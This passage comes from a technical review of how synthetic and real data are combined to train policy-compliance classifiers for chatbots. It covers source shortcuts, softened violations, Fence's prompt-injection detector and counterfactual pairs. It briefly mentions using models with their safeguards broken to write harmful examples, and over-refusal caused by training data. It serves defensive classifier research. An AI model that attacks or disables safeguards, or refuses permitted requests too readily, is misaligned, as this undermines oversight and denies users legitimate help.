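The later check is more convincing. Three people reviewed 743 finished examples, which the researchers chose to be harder than usual, with a median of 10 rules per policy instead of 4 and 6 turns per conversation instead of 2. The reviewers agreed with 92.6% of the labels (Cohen's kappa 0.85), which is good for a hard sample but leaves about 55 labels in dispute. Only one person reviewed each example, so it is unclear how many of these disputes come from GPT-4o's mistakes, reviewers' mistakes, or cases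 on which any two people might disagree.

Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B, an open 4-billion-parameter model, on 40,000 DynaBench examples raised its F1 from 26.7% to 75.9% on the researchers' own test set of 543 dialogues. People planned the test dialogues by hand, and none of their rules appeared in training. But a language model also helped write the dialogues, so they probably share some of the training set's style.

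The gain was smaller on WildGuard, a collection of conventional safety examples. With a longer training recipe that included written reasoning, the same model scored 68.0% on WildGuard when trained on DynaBench data and 79.6% when trained on existing safety datasets. Training on a wide variety of business rules teaches a classifier to read policies, but it doesn't replace examples of the content an operator cares about.

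### Keeping the behaviour and inventing the policy

In *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance*, Wen, Mo and colleagues (2026) reverse the process by keeping recorded behaviour as it is and writing policies that it may or may not break. Their dataset, PolicyGuardBench, starts from 733 trajectories, which are logs of the steps an AI agent took on WebArena, a set of test websites for shopping, maps, forums and similar tasks. A cleaned-up trajectory lists steps such as clicking the link "My Account", scrolling the page and clicking the button "View Order".

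The researchers gave GPT-4o the steps and outcome of each trajectory, and it generated two or three rules that someone could check against that trajectory, such as not clicking "Delete" without a prior confirmation step. People then curated the rules, leaving 2,195 policies. A program matched policies with trajectories by similarity of meaning and by trigger words such as "confirm". The researchers also added compliant pairs by matching trajectories with randomly chosen policies from the same website that the trajectories did not break. They selected 59,997 pairs in all, of which 42.4% are violations.

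People first annotated a sample to settle the guidelines. The open model gpt-oss-120b then labelled the rest in the same way, with a confidence score, and people reviewed the doubtful cases. In a separate check of 287 pairs, human labels matched the dataset's 89.8% of the time. Most disagreements came from ambiguous policies or from trajectories that required specialist knowledge to interpret.

The agent really took these steps, so no model has to write bad behaviour and nothing gets softened. Each trajectory is also paired with many policies, about 82 on average, so the classifier has to look at the policy to get the label right. Training on this data improved Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 69.0% to 90.1%, close to the 90.5% of a prompted model with 70 billion parameters. When Wen and colleagues left one website out of training and tested on it, accuracy averaged 90.8%, compared with 93.3% on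 the websites included in training. However, all five websites share the same agent and policy writer, so this is an easier transfer than moving to another company's chatbot. If about one label in ten differs from a careful human reading, small differences between models near 90% accuracy don't mean much.

This method cannot produce examples of behaviour that never occurred. Suppose the medical chatbot's operator has a policy that forbids giving doses, and the chatbot has never given one. The operator can write a new policy against home remedies, which makes a logged answer such as "Rest and drink plenty of water" a violation. That may help a classifier learn to compare answers with rules, but it still provides no example of an answer that gives a dose. The invented policies are also a little unnatural, since GPT-4o wrote them to fit steps it had just seen. One requires the agent to confirm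 the user's intent before clicking "My Account", which few real companies would demand.

The trajectories all come from web tasks and contain only text, without screenshots or page layout. Wen and colleagues trace some of their classifier's errors to the missing visual context.

### When the generator won't write a real violation

Most commercial models have had safety training, which makes it harder for them to write violations. Outright refusals are easy to find and delete, but softened violations do more damage. For example, an operator asks for an answer that gives the user a dose, and the generator writes, "Adults often take ibuprofen for this, but please check the right amount with your pharmacist." This answer complies with the policy, but if the operator trusts the requested label, it enters the training set as a violation, and the classifier learns to flag the cautious answers that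 the policy was meant to encourage. Baracaldo and colleagues similarly warn that training chatbots on harmless prompts in place of adversarial ones leads to excessive refusals.

The generator's standard for a bad answer may also differ from the policy's. Asked to break medical rules, a model might produce reckless advice, such as swallowing a whole packet of pills, but the violations the operator has to catch are mostly polite and often medically correct. IBM's two sample policies on alcohol show how far a written rule can depart from general norms. In the policy for places where adults can legally drink, the rule for requests about minors forbids encouraging underage drinking but allows information about the legal drinking age. The policy for places where alcohol is prohibited forbids any recipe that contains it. A recipe for beef in red wine would violate that second policy, but a generator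 relying on general norms about harm would probably never produce one as an example of a violation.

The simplest remedy for a generator that refuses to write harmful examples is to use one with less safety training. Anthropic has its helpful-only models, but few other operators have anything similar. *Aegis2.0* (2025) used an older open model, Mistral-7B-v0.1, which complied with many harmful requests. This left the dataset short of refusals, so a different model, Gemma-2-27B, was used to write 5,200 examples of refusing or redirecting the user. *SingGuard* (2026) similarly describes using a model with its safeguards broken to write the harmful texts and a safety-trained model to write the harmless ones. The classifier may then learn to distinguish the two models instead of the two classes.

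IBM's remedy is to use the policy at every stage. Its software puts the "cannot contain" list into the prompt that generates requests, then has Granite Guardian, IBM's own classifier, judge each request by the policy's definition. The software keeps only the requests that Granite Guardian rates unsafe. An earlier version did not use the policy, and for some risks it produced harmless examples without any warning. With the policy included, the developers could see this failure and respond by adding more sample texts to the prompt.

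This evidence is thin because Baracaldo and colleagues don't report how many examples failed before or after the change. Their software also pairs violating requests with answers that follow the policy, because it is mainly meant for training chatbots. To train a classifier for outputs, an operator would have to change the later stages to generate forbidden answers and keep those that the filter rates unsafe. The filter also removes harmless requests that look malicious. A classifier could learn a lot from these, so it would be better to relabel them than to discard them.

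### Why the examples come out alike

If an operator asks a model 1,000 times for an answer that gives a dose, a large share of the results will probably involve ibuprofen and a headache. Each request starts without a record of the model's earlier answers, so the model keeps returning to its most probable ones. *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) identifies this lack of memory as a cause of repetition over hundreds of batches. Safety and helpfulness training may add to the repetition. According to research cited in *Multi-Sample Prompting and Actor-Critic Prompt Optimization for Diverse Synthetic Data Generation* (2025), human raters prefer familiar text, and models that learn from their ratings drift towards stereotypes. *BARRED* (2026), which also concerns classifiers for custom policies, names this clustering around common answers as a key difficulty.

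Random slots like those OpenAI used in 2022 increase variety, but according to the same paper on multi-sample prompting, data generated this way was still less varied than real data. A higher temperature makes a model choose less probable words, but it can also lower label accuracy, presumably because the text departs from what the operator requested. IBM's software draws a new set of sample texts for the prompt in each round, so the variety of its output depends on how many samples the operator supplies. *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation* adds a filter in which the model estimates how likely each of its own outputs was, so that the obvious ones can be dropped. Later batches are then generated to cover what the earlier ones missed.

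Translation adds another kind of variety, but it can change the correct label. *SingGuard* rechecks every translated example against the policy, because translation may weaken a harmful text or change whether it is a violation. For example, "you could take two" and "you should take two" might have the same translation in another language.

Rewriting real texts may work better than any of these. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) compares real online messages, the same messages after a model rewrote them to remove toxic content, and conversations a model invented. The invented conversations fell into several dense clusters. The rewritten messages did not, and they were slightly more varied than the originals on the paper's measures. For the dose rule, an operator could have a model insert a dose into real compliant answers. The length, tone and subject would then come from actual use, and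 the model would add only the violation. However, the experiment removed bad content, and a safety-trained model may be more likely to refuse to add it.

### Licences

The provider of a generator may restrict what customers train on its outputs. OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 forbids customers to use outputs to develop models that compete with its products. It exempts models that mainly classify or organise data, if the customer doesn't distribute them or offer them commercially to third parties. Under those terms, a company could train a policy classifier for its own chatbot, but it couldn't rely on the exemption if it sold the classifier or published its weights. Anthropic's terms for schools forbid using its services to train competing AI models without express approval, but it is unclear whether a small classifier competes with a general chatbot. Providers can change such terms,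 so an operator should check the current version before generating examples.

IBM chooses generators whose licences allow training on their outputs, and its sample configuration uses Mixtral, an open model. This limits the choice of generator, and for some risks the open models that Baracaldo and colleagues tried were the ones that had trouble writing malicious examples.

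## What goes wrong when real and synthetic examples are mixed?

An operator usually has plenty of real compliant answers from the logs but has to generate most of the violations. In the combined dataset, the classes therefore differ in origin as well as content. A classifier may then take a source shortcut, telling the classes apart by where a text came from instead of by its content.

### The arithmetic of the shortcut

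Suppose the operator of the medical chatbot trains a classifier on 500 synthetic violations and 500 real compliant answers. The classifier could label all 1,000 correctly by treating every synthetic answer as a violation and every real one as compliant. In use, every answer is a real one from the chatbot, so this classifier would miss every violation.

If 250 of the 500 violations are real, the rule gets those 250 wrong and scores 75%. If the training set has 250 texts for each of the four combinations of source and label, the rule scores 50%, no better than a coin toss. More generally, let a be the share of violations that are synthetic and b the share of compliant examples that are synthetic. With classes of equal size, the rule's accuracy is

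1/2 + (a − b)/2.

The formula doesn't include the overall share of synthetic text. A training set that is 90% synthetic in both classes gives the rule no advantage, while a set that is only 25% synthetic makes it 75% accurate if all the synthetic texts are violations. That figure understates the problem, because a classifier that recognises the generator's style can label every synthetic text correctly without looking at the advice in it. In the worst case, the classifier learns what a violation is from only the 250 real violations.

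The style of synthetic examples can be easy to recognise. *So let's replace this phrase with insult* (2025) compares toxic sentences written by people and by language models. In its example, the human versions use three different insults and the machine versions repeat one. A chatbot's real answers are also machine-written, so a policy classifier would be separating text from two models, or from two prompts to the same model. The difference in style is probably fainter there, but collections of text tend to be easy to tell apart. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained a simple classifier on a language model's internal activations to identify which of 18 datasets a prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing.

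### A direct test with fake news

Su, Cardie and Nakov (2023), in *Adapting Fake News Detection to the Era of Large Language Models*, measured the shortcut directly. They had ChatGPT write fake articles and paraphrase real ones, using a prompt meant to make the machine's style less obvious. They then trained RoBERTa-large, a small text classifier, on human-written real news and a mixture of human and ChatGPT fakes, varying the proportions of the mixture. The table gives the percentage of each kind of test article that the classifier labelled correctly.

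| Share of training fakes by ChatGPT | Human fakes | ChatGPT fakes | Human real news | ChatGPT paraphrases of real news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.9 | 85.4 | 83.7 | 79.9 |
| 33% | 80.4 | 99.6 | 77.3 | 21.5 |
| 50% | 75.4 | 99.8 | 80.7 | 19.5 |
| 67% | 68.8 | 99.8 | 83.5 | 18.1 |
| 100% | 12.1 | 99.8 | 97.6 | 19.8 |

The bottom row has the same pattern as the medical chatbot's 500 and 500. The detector caught nearly every machine-written fake and missed seven out of eight human-written ones. It had learned a little more than whether a human or a machine wrote the article, since it still classified a fifth of the paraphrased real articles as real, but almost none of the ChatGPT fakes.

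For a policy classifier, the two columns of human-written news matter most, because they represent texts from the source that the classifier will judge. On those, replacing half of the real violations with synthetic ones lowered scores by only two or three points. The last column would matter if the operator changed the chatbot's model. If the new model wrote like the generator, its compliant answers would have the style that the classifier associates with violations, and false alarms could rise sharply even if the advice stayed the same. *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models* (2023) reports the same kind of error, in which detectors call truthful articles fake because a machine wrote them.

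Adding the missing combination helps, but it also increases false alarms. When ChatGPT had written half of the real news and half of the fakes in the training data, accuracy on paraphrased real news rose to 86.8%, and the detector caught 84.0% of human fakes. But accuracy on human-written real news fell to 66.6%, which means the detector flagged a third of those articles as fake. Su and colleagues therefore recommend training only on human-written articles when the test articles resemble the training ones. An operator with hardly any real violations can't rely only on human-written examples, but it can keep all its real compliant answers and add synthetic compliant ones.

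### JPMorgan's Fence

*Fence* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, JPMorgan, 2026) trained two classifiers on data in which every violation was synthetic and every compliant example was real. Both judge user queries rather than a chatbot's answers. One detects off-topic questions to a help chatbot for a cash management product, and was trained on 250 real queries and 250 synthetic ones. The other detects prompt injections, which try to override a system's instructions, in queries to a search tool for financial reports, and was trained on 500 of each.

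The method tries to make the synthetic queries hard to distinguish from real ones. A generator model receives some harmless real queries and a written definition of what the classifier should block. It either writes new violations or alters the real queries until they break the rule. A second model, the discriminator, sees one real and one synthetic query, guesses which is which, and explains its guess. A program then summarises two things from these explanations: the features that gave synthetic queries away (S_helpful) and the features that fooled the discriminator (S_confusing). A third model, the optimiser O, rewrites the generator's prompt p to produce fewer of the first and more of the second:

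p_(t+1) = O(p_t, S_helpful, S_confusing).

The cycle repeats until it reaches a set number of rounds or the optimiser's expected gain is small. It changes only the generator's prompt, not its parameters.

The researchers tested the classifiers on real queries with human labels and compared the full method with a single pass through the generator. They report macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the unsafe and safe classes. The last row of the table, calculated from the test set sizes, shows what a classifier would score by always answering "safe".

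| Classifier | Off-topic: macro F1 | Off-topic: accuracy | Injection: macro F1 | Injection: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B, full method | 0.66 | 76% | 0.92 | 95% |
| Gemma-3-1B, single pass | 0.45 | 73% | 0.86 | 92% |
| GPT-5.2, prompted | 0.45 | 72% | 0.73 | 78% |
| Gemma-3-1B, no training | 0.44 | 77% | 0.45 | 80% |
| "Safe" every time | 0.44 | 77% | 0.45 | 80% |

Accuracy would be a poor way to rank the models here. The off-topic test has 154 safe queries and 46 unsafe ones, so a baseline that always answers "safe" is right 77% of the time, more often than the best trained classifier. The untrained Gemma model gets the same scores as this baseline on both tests, so it probably called almost everything safe.

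The single-pass classifier's off-topic scores, 73% accuracy and a macro F1 of 0.45, imply that it caught only about two of the 46 off-topic queries. That is close to what a classifier would catch if it relied only on whether an example was real or synthetic. The full method's scores imply that it caught about 22, with roughly 24 false alarms, which is much better but still poor. The single pass hurt prompt-injection detection much less, perhaps because injections contain distinctive instructions that a small model can learn alongside the style.

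The experiment doesn't prove that the shortcut caused the difference. Better prompts may also have produced more varied or more relevant violations, and Lakara and colleagues don't report how often the discriminator still guessed correctly at the end. A third training set, with synthetic safe queries added, would have helped distinguish these explanations. The validation sets also contained synthetic data, and the developers used them to choose which saved version of each model to keep, so a version that relied entirely on the shortcut would have scored very well on them.

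The discriminator also picked up a shortcut. At first, the researchers tried to improve its prompt during the cycle too. One rewrite described real data as safe and synthetic data as harmful, and told the discriminator to look for harmful content. The two distinctions coincide in this dataset, so judging harm is a good way to guess the source. But a generator that had to fool this discriminator would be pushed towards writing harmless queries, which would then enter the training set labelled as violations. The researchers therefore froze the discriminator's original prompt, which tells it to judge only by language patterns, fluency and similar features.

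### When more synthetic data makes things worse

Mixing can also add wrong labels. Markov and colleagues made their classifier worse by adding two unchecked synthetic texts for every labelled text they already had. The paper gives no error rates, but suppose, for illustration, that 3% of the original labels and 15% of the synthetic ones were wrong. Then (3 + 2 × 15) / 3 = 11% of the labels in the combined set would be wrong, almost four times the original rate.

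A smaller, more carefully constructed set of synthetic examples helped the same project. The developers had noticed that their classifier gave high hate scores to harmless phrases that mention a group, such as "black women". They wrote sentence templates like "[subject] is selfish" and filled the slot with either a group of people, to make a hateful sentence, or an object such as "black blanket", to make a harmless one. Adding 69,000 curated synthetic examples raised the area under the precision-recall curve for hate from 0.417 to 0.551. Because each template produced both labels, the classifier could not infer the label from the template or from the fact that an example was synthetic, and had to use the combination of subject and insult.

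The operator of the medical chatbot could do something similar when inserting doses into real answers. One copy of an answer would get "Your usual dose is two tablets" and another "The leaflet lists the usual dose". *Artificial Conversations, Real Results* (2025) offers some support for editing real text. It took sentences from real Italian job descriptions and swapped job titles or adjectives for versions with different grammatical endings. A model fine-tuned on the edited sentences did better than the alternatives, even on real test data. However, the task is narrow, and inserting a dose takes more rewriting than changing a word ending.

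### Domain-adversarial training

Instead of changing the data, Markov and colleagues also tried to stop the model from representing where a text came from. Their network has three parts. A feature extractor f_z turns a text x into a list of numbers. A set of classification heads f_c predicts the policy categories from those numbers, and a critic f_d turns the same numbers into a single score. The critic tries to give the two sources different average scores. If D_s is the labelled public and synthetic data, and D_t the production traffic, the difference is

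L_d = | E_(x in D_s) f_d(f_z(x)) − E_(x in D_t) f_d(f_z(x)) |,

where E stands for the average over a source. The training program then solves

min over θ_z, θ_c of { L_c + λ · max over θ_d of L_d }.

Here L_c is the ordinary classification loss, and θ_z, θ_c and θ_d are the parameters of the three parts. Training adjusts the critic's parameters, θ_d, to widen the difference between sources, and the feature extractor's parameters, θ_z, to shrink it while keeping the classification loss low. If this works, the critic can no longer use the features to identify a text's source, so the classification heads can make less use of that information. The constant λ, which the developers set to 0.01, controls how much weight is given to shrinking the difference. They also kept every critic parameter between −0.01 and 0.01, since the critic could otherwise widen the difference by producing larger numbers.

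The production texts need no labels, so the method is attractive to an operator that has plenty of logged texts but no reviewers to label them. The developers used 100,000 unlabelled texts. The table shows scores on production traffic for four categories, without and with adversarial training.

| Category | Public data | Public and synthetic | Public, synthetic and labelled production |
|---|---|---|---|
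| Self-harm | 0.063 → 0.281 | 0.086 → 0.296 | 0.621 → 0.632 |
| Graphic violence | 0.165 → 0.453 | 0.093 → 0.507 | 0.443 → 0.533 |
| Hate | 0.417 → 0.491 | 0.551 → 0.476 | 0.843 → 0.818 |
| Sexual content | 0.698 → 0.730 | 0.726 → 0.745 | 0.943 → 0.939 |

Adversarial training helped all eight categories when only public labels were available, and it still helped the weakest ones later. However, it made results for hate worse once the training set included the curated synthetic examples. For most categories, labelled production texts helped far more than adversarial training. Adding synthetic data by itself improved seven of the eight categories but made graphic violence worse, from 0.165 to 0.093, as the first number in each cell shows.

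This method would fail on the medical chatbot's data, where all 500 violations are synthetic and all 500 compliant answers are real. The extractor could prevent the critic from detecting the source only by making the two classes look alike, which would also hide the label. Each source needs examples of both classes before the method can work.

Fomin's results are discouraging even for more mixed data. Fomin trained classifiers to recognise malicious prompts using 17 datasets, 11 of which contain only malicious or only benign prompts. In ordinary testing, a malicious prompt scored higher than a benign one 99.6% of the time. When Fomin left a dataset out of training and tested on it, the figure fell to 91.2%. Seven standard remedies, including domain-adversarial training, changed accuracy on left-out datasets by between −1.75 and +0.7 percentage points.

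Fomin doesn't claim that shortcuts cause the gap. Removing the 14 features that looked most like shortcuts hardly changed the result, apparently because other features carried the same information. Five datasets that contain both classes also showed a gap of 12.5 points in accuracy, so separating the classes by source can't fully explain it.

### Is there a best ratio of real to synthetic?

Experiments that gradually vary the ratio of real to synthetic data in a guard model are hard to find. Developers more often remove one source entirely. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) does this for a guard model from the gaming company Roblox. Without synthetic data, the model's F1 fell from 79.6% to 20.3% on Roblox's own benchmark and from 70.3% to 49.2% on OpenAI's public moderation set. The first drop is so large partly because public datasets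 don't cover Roblox's detailed policies. The model needed synthetic data, but the experiment doesn't show whether half as much would have been enough.

Other removals had smaller effects. *ExpGuard* (2026) describes a guard model for specialised fields. Removing the training data from those fields cut F1 on the paper's own test prompts from 93.3% to 85.3%, while removing prompts collected "in the wild" cut it only to 93.2%. Removing the "in the wild" prompts had a slightly larger effect on public benchmarks, where F1 fell from 85.7% to 84.1%. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), which describes a guard for AI agents, compares training on each of two data sources with training on both. Training on both gave the best macro F1 at every model size, but that training set was also the largest.

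Adding data from another source can also hurt performance. *LionGuard 2* (2025) trained a moderation classifier adapted to Singapore and dropped three public datasets because they lowered test performance. A language model had relabelled all the candidate datasets, so clashing label definitions were probably not the main reason. One dataset it kept consists of titles from an adult video site. Few of these titles are probably harmless, so a classifier could learn to treat short titles as sexual.

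Studies that do vary the ratio come from other fields and disagree, so their best ratios are not sensible defaults for a policy classifier. *An Eight-Layer Framework for Synthetic ATC Speech Generation* (2026) tests speech recognition for air traffic control, where 30% synthetic speech gave fewer errors than 50% or 70%. In *The Effects of Synthetic Data and Label Distribution on Canola Branch Counting* (2026), the best mixture had seven synthetic images for each real one (88% synthetic) and reduced the counting error by 7.6% compared with real images alone. Anything from 7 to 18 synthetic images per real one worked about equally well, but beyond about 22 the results were worse than with no synthetic images.

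A fair ratio test is harder to design than it looks. *Synthetic Data for Veterinary EHR De-identification* (2026) keeps all R = 1,249 real veterinary notes and adds S synthetic ones to reach a target synthetic share f, so that

S = R · f / (1 − f).

If synthetic examples are added to a fixed set of real ones, a 50% synthetic share doubles the training set, and a target of 90% makes it more than nine times as large. The model then gets many more parameter updates, so an improvement might come from longer training. Keeping the total fixed creates the opposite problem, because each synthetic text replaces a real one. In the speech study, models given more synthetic speech had similarly trained on fewer real examples by any given step.

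Experiments with a policy classifier should also keep the balance of synthetic examples between the two classes constant. If an operator adds synthetic violations but no synthetic compliant examples, a − b in the earlier formula rises, so the shortcut becomes more useful as the ratio rises. A cleaner experiment would keep all the real examples, add synthetic ones to both classes at the same rate, fix the number of updates, and score every version on real outputs.

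### Does a classifier always use the shortcut?

Two papers from October 2026 seem to give opposite answers, although neither studied policy classifiers.

Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?*, ask when low error on synthetic data guarantees low error on real data. The guarantee holds if the generator can produce everything that occurs in reality and doesn't produce any of it far too rarely, though learning is slower in some cases. It fails if some real examples lie outside the generator's range, because a flexible enough classifier could be right on every synthetic example and wrong on all of those real ones. No amount of synthetic data would reveal these errors. This can happen even when every real example closely resembles a synthetic one.

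A guarantee is possible again if the classifier's score can't change abruptly. Each synthetic example that the classifier labels correctly then has a region around it where the score stays on the same side of the decision boundary. If the true label also stays the same within these regions, the classifier gives the best possible label to every real example inside them. Its additional error on real data is therefore at most the share of real examples outside all the regions.

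The researchers tested the worst case with pictures of big cats and bears. They used four image generators to make 32,200 synthetic counterparts to 10,400 real photographs, and found that a classifier could separate real from synthetic almost perfectly. They then trained a model on correctly labelled synthetic images and deliberately mislabelled real ones, and its error was 0.5% on synthetic images and 99.25% on real ones. Ordinary training produced no gap close to this size. Across 90 ordinarily trained models, those with lower synthetic error usually had lower real error too, and for one generator the synthetic error accounted for 92% of the variation in real error.

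Xin (2026), in *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut*, audited a multiple-choice dataset in which the correct option is always real text and a language model wrote all the wrong ones. A classifier that used only five surface statistics, such as the share of rare words and the variation in sentence length, could barely tell correct options from wrong ones, scoring 0.562 where 0.5 is chance. Xin then trained one small model on the original questions and another, the control, on a version in which a language model had reworded every option. Xin tested both on reworded questions, first as they were and then with one wrong option restored to its original wording. Accuracy fell by 2.1 points for the model trained on the original questions and by 2.7 points for the control, so there was no sign that the first model had learned to use the difference between real and generated text as a shortcut.

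This is weak evidence that shortcuts are harmless. Each model was trained only once, for 60 steps, and both scored below the 25% expected from guessing on the reworded questions. With 900 test questions, a difference of 0.6 points could easily be due to chance. The test may also have missed a learned preference for human text, because a language model wrote the restored option and such a preference would not have led a model to choose it.

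The two results are compatible because the sources were much harder to tell apart in one case than in the other. Xin's wrong options in computer code were often the correct answer with a single symbol changed, which left almost no difference in style for a classifier to learn. The image generators left traces that a network found nearly every time. An operator should therefore measure how easily its own real and synthetic examples can be told apart before deciding how much to worry.

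### Testing for the shortcut

A simple first test is to train a classifier to guess whether a text is real or synthetic. It should see only one class at a time, such as compliant answers, because otherwise it can use differences in content, as Fence's discriminator did. Xin's surface statistics are enough for this test and need no graphics processor. A score near chance is reassuring but not conclusive, since a language model can pick up subtler patterns. A high score shows only that a compliance classifier could use the difference between real and synthetic text as a shortcut, not that it does.

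To find out whether the policy classifier relies on an example's source, the operator can score the four combinations of source and label separately. A classifier that relies on the source does well on synthetic violations and real compliant answers, and badly on real violations and synthetic compliant answers. The test needs only a small number of real violations. Fifty are enough to reveal the problem if the classifier catches 99% of the synthetic violations but only 6 of the real ones. A test set in which all the violations are synthetic would hide the problem.

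An operator with no real violations can still test for false alarms by having the generator reword 200 real compliant answers without changing the advice, then checking by hand that they still comply. If the classifier flags 2% of the originals but 30% of the reworded versions, it is reacting to the generator's style. In the reverse test, the chatbot's own model rewords the synthetic violations. If the classifier then gives them lower scores even though they still contain the forbidden dose, it was relying on the original wording.

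When the training data comes from several generators or datasets, Fomin's procedure of leaving out one source at a time shows how much performance on a source depends on having trained on it. This requires one training run per source, which is practical for a small model with LoRA. The procedure can still overestimate performance on new sources if all the generators used similar prompts, because the omitted source will then resemble the others.

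The most direct way to test whether a classifier is using the source of an example to judge compliance is to have one model reword every training example in both classes, train a second classifier on the result, and compare the two classifiers on real outputs. If the second catches more real violations, the first was probably using the source. Rewording can also soften violations, so someone has to check a sample of the labels before trusting the comparison.

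## When are synthetic examples too easy or too hard?

Even when both classes come from the same source, a classifier can separate them by the string "mg" if every violation openly states a dose and every compliant example is small talk. It will then miss politely worded violations and flag innocent answers on the same topic. The usual remedy is to add near-miss examples, which many papers call hard negatives. These comply with the policy but closely resemble violations in topic and wording. Subtle violations serve the same purpose in the other class. But repeatedly making the examples harder eventually produces texts that nobody can label with confidence.

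### Five answers to one question

Suppose a user tells the medical chatbot that two ibuprofen tablets helped a sore knee yesterday, and asks how much to take today. The dose rule prohibits giving this user an amount or a frequency but allows general information. The table lists five possible answers, from a blatant violation to one that the rule doesn't settle.

| Answer | Label | What the classifier can learn |
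|---|---|---|
| "Take 400 mg of ibuprofen three times a day." | Violating | An amount next to a medicine is a warning sign. |
| "I'm no doctor, but for a knee like that I'd have two with breakfast and two with dinner." | Violating | A dose doesn't need "mg", and a disclaimer doesn't excuse it. |
| "The 400 mg on the box is the amount in each tablet. A pharmacist can tell you how many to take." | Compliant | An amount is not enough to make a violation. |
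| "Since yesterday's amount helped, I'd stick with it." | Violating | The dose can be in the user's message instead of the answer. |
| "The leaflet lists one or two tablets up to three times a day for adults." | Unsettled | Whatever the labeller happened to decide. |

A training set needs some blatant violations, because the classifier will have to catch them in use and they give it clear examples to start from. But a classifier trained only on blatant violations and small talk would probably miss the breakfast-and-dinner answer and flag the explanation of the box.

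The leaflet answer causes a different problem because it repeats public information, which the policy allows, in reply to someone who asked for a personal dose. It is better to leave such answers out until someone decides whether they comply. A generator designed to produce borderline cases, as BARRED's is, will write more of them.

Some examples are hard only because they are contrived. A limerick whose first letters spell out a dose clearly violates the rule, but the chatbot will hardly ever write one. If 200 of 500 violations are puzzles like this, only 300 show what ordinary violations look like.

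### How a phrase becomes a verdict

OpenAI's 2022 moderation classifier rated the bare phrase "all immigrants." as hateful. Markov and colleagues traced this to the training data, where 17 of the 21 examples containing the phrase were hateful. One of the four harmless examples warned that threatening to kill all immigrants leads to jail. The training data needed more examples like this one, which are harmless but closely resemble hateful text.

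They looked for such phrases with a simple program that removed words from a training text while the classifier's score stayed above 0.8. The average text shrank from 722 characters to 16. According to other classifiers and keyword lists, about 97% of the remaining fragments were unsafe. This is reassuring for slurs, but a fragment like "400 mg" can't show whether an answer breaks the dose rule. An operator could run the same program on its own classifier. If "400 mg" alone keeps the score high, the training data needs more compliant answers that mention amounts.

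Classifiers can also learn shortcuts from features other than words. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a July report from Astroware AI, describes two small classifiers that cover 46 languages. In an early design, the developers translated only the harmful examples, so the classifier learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. Length and formatting can mislead a classifier in the same way if they correlate with one label.

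### Changing only what decides the label

A paired counterfactual is two texts on the same topic, in nearly the same words, that differ in whatever decides the label. The idea of training on such pairs comes largely from Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton's *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019). They paid crowd workers to reverse the sentiment of film reviews while keeping each review coherent and changing nothing unnecessarily. One worker changed "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" to "one of the wildest" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8.

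Pairs work because both versions share most of their words. In the original data, "horror" was more common in negative reviews and "romantic" in positive ones. Editors had no reason to change either word, so each appeared in both the positive and negative versions of a review and no longer predicted the label. Similarly, if each of the 21 texts containing "all immigrants" had a counterpart that kept the phrase but had the opposite label, the phrase would appear in 21 hateful and 21 harmless texts.

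The table compares two versions of BERT, a small language model from 2018, each trained on about 3,400 reviews. One was trained only on original reviews, and the other on 1,700 originals and their edited counterparts. The figures show the percentage of test texts each version classified correctly.

| Training reviews | Original film reviews | Edited film reviews | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
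| All original | 90.2 | 86.1 | 80.0 | 79.3 | 85.3 |
| Half original, half edited | 88.5 | 95.1 | 85.1 | 82.9 | 89.4 |

Training on the pairs lowered scores by 1.7 points on ordinary film reviews but raised them by 3.6 to 5.1 points on texts from other sources. That is a good trade for an operator whose synthetic examples differ from its real outputs. BERT distinguished edited reviews from originals 77% of the time, so editing left traces. But both groups were half positive and half negative, so the traces did not reveal the label. Each edit cost $0.65 and took a worker about five minutes.

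Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, used similar edits for testing. Experts took examples from ten existing test sets and made small changes that usually altered the correct answer. Scores fell by up to 25% on the altered versions. The paper also proposes a stricter measure, consistency, which counts a model as right only if it answers every version in a group correctly. If both answers in each pair contain "mg", a classifier that flags every answer containing "mg" would score 50%, but its consistency would be zero. A good result is only weak evidence that a classifier draws the line in the right place, because no set of edits covers every way to cross it, but a poor result proves that the classifier draws it in the wrong place. Gardner and colleagues also kept such edits out of the training data, since a model could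 learn the editors' habits.

OpenAI used sentence templates, such as "[subject] is selfish", to generate paired examples automatically and with little effort. These were among the 69,000 synthetic examples that raised average precision (the area under the precision-recall curve) on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551, and Markov and colleagues credit the contrast between subjects for the improvement. But in the published template, every sentence that names a group is hateful, so a classifier can't learn from it that a group's name is harmless by itself. The full set presumably also contained harmless sentences about groups.

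The experiment doesn't show how much the pairing mattered, because it didn't include a comparison with 69,000 unpaired examples. Adding the same set also raised average precision on sexual content involving minors from 0.592 to 0.779. Templates about selfish groups can hardly explain that gain, so the set probably contained other useful material, which may also have improved hate detection.

### A test on classifiers that judge outputs

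Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, compare training with and without pairs of responses. They trained Qwen3-8B to decide whether a response meets a criterion, with a separate LoRA adapter for each of six criteria. For every labelled response, one large model wrote a second response to the same query that was meant to deserve the opposite label. Another model then compared the two responses, once in each order. They kept the pair for training only if both verdicts matched the intended labels. The small model learned both to label single responses and to choose which response in a pair met the criterion, but in use it only labels single responses.

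Averaged over the six criteria, macro F1 rose from 87.9% to 90.4%. The gain was largest on hallucination, from 94.9% to 99.6%. The two criteria closest to a safety policy improved less, with criminality rising from 89.4% to 91.3% and safety leakage from 88.6% to 89.6%. The reported margins of error on these two, about half a point to one point, come from repeating only the judging, not the training, so the one-point gain on safety leakage could be due to chance. The model that used pairs also trained on more examples, which may explain part of its gain. A model trained only on pairs averaged 75.9%, barely above the untrained model's 74.5%, so pairs cannot replace ordinary labelled examples.

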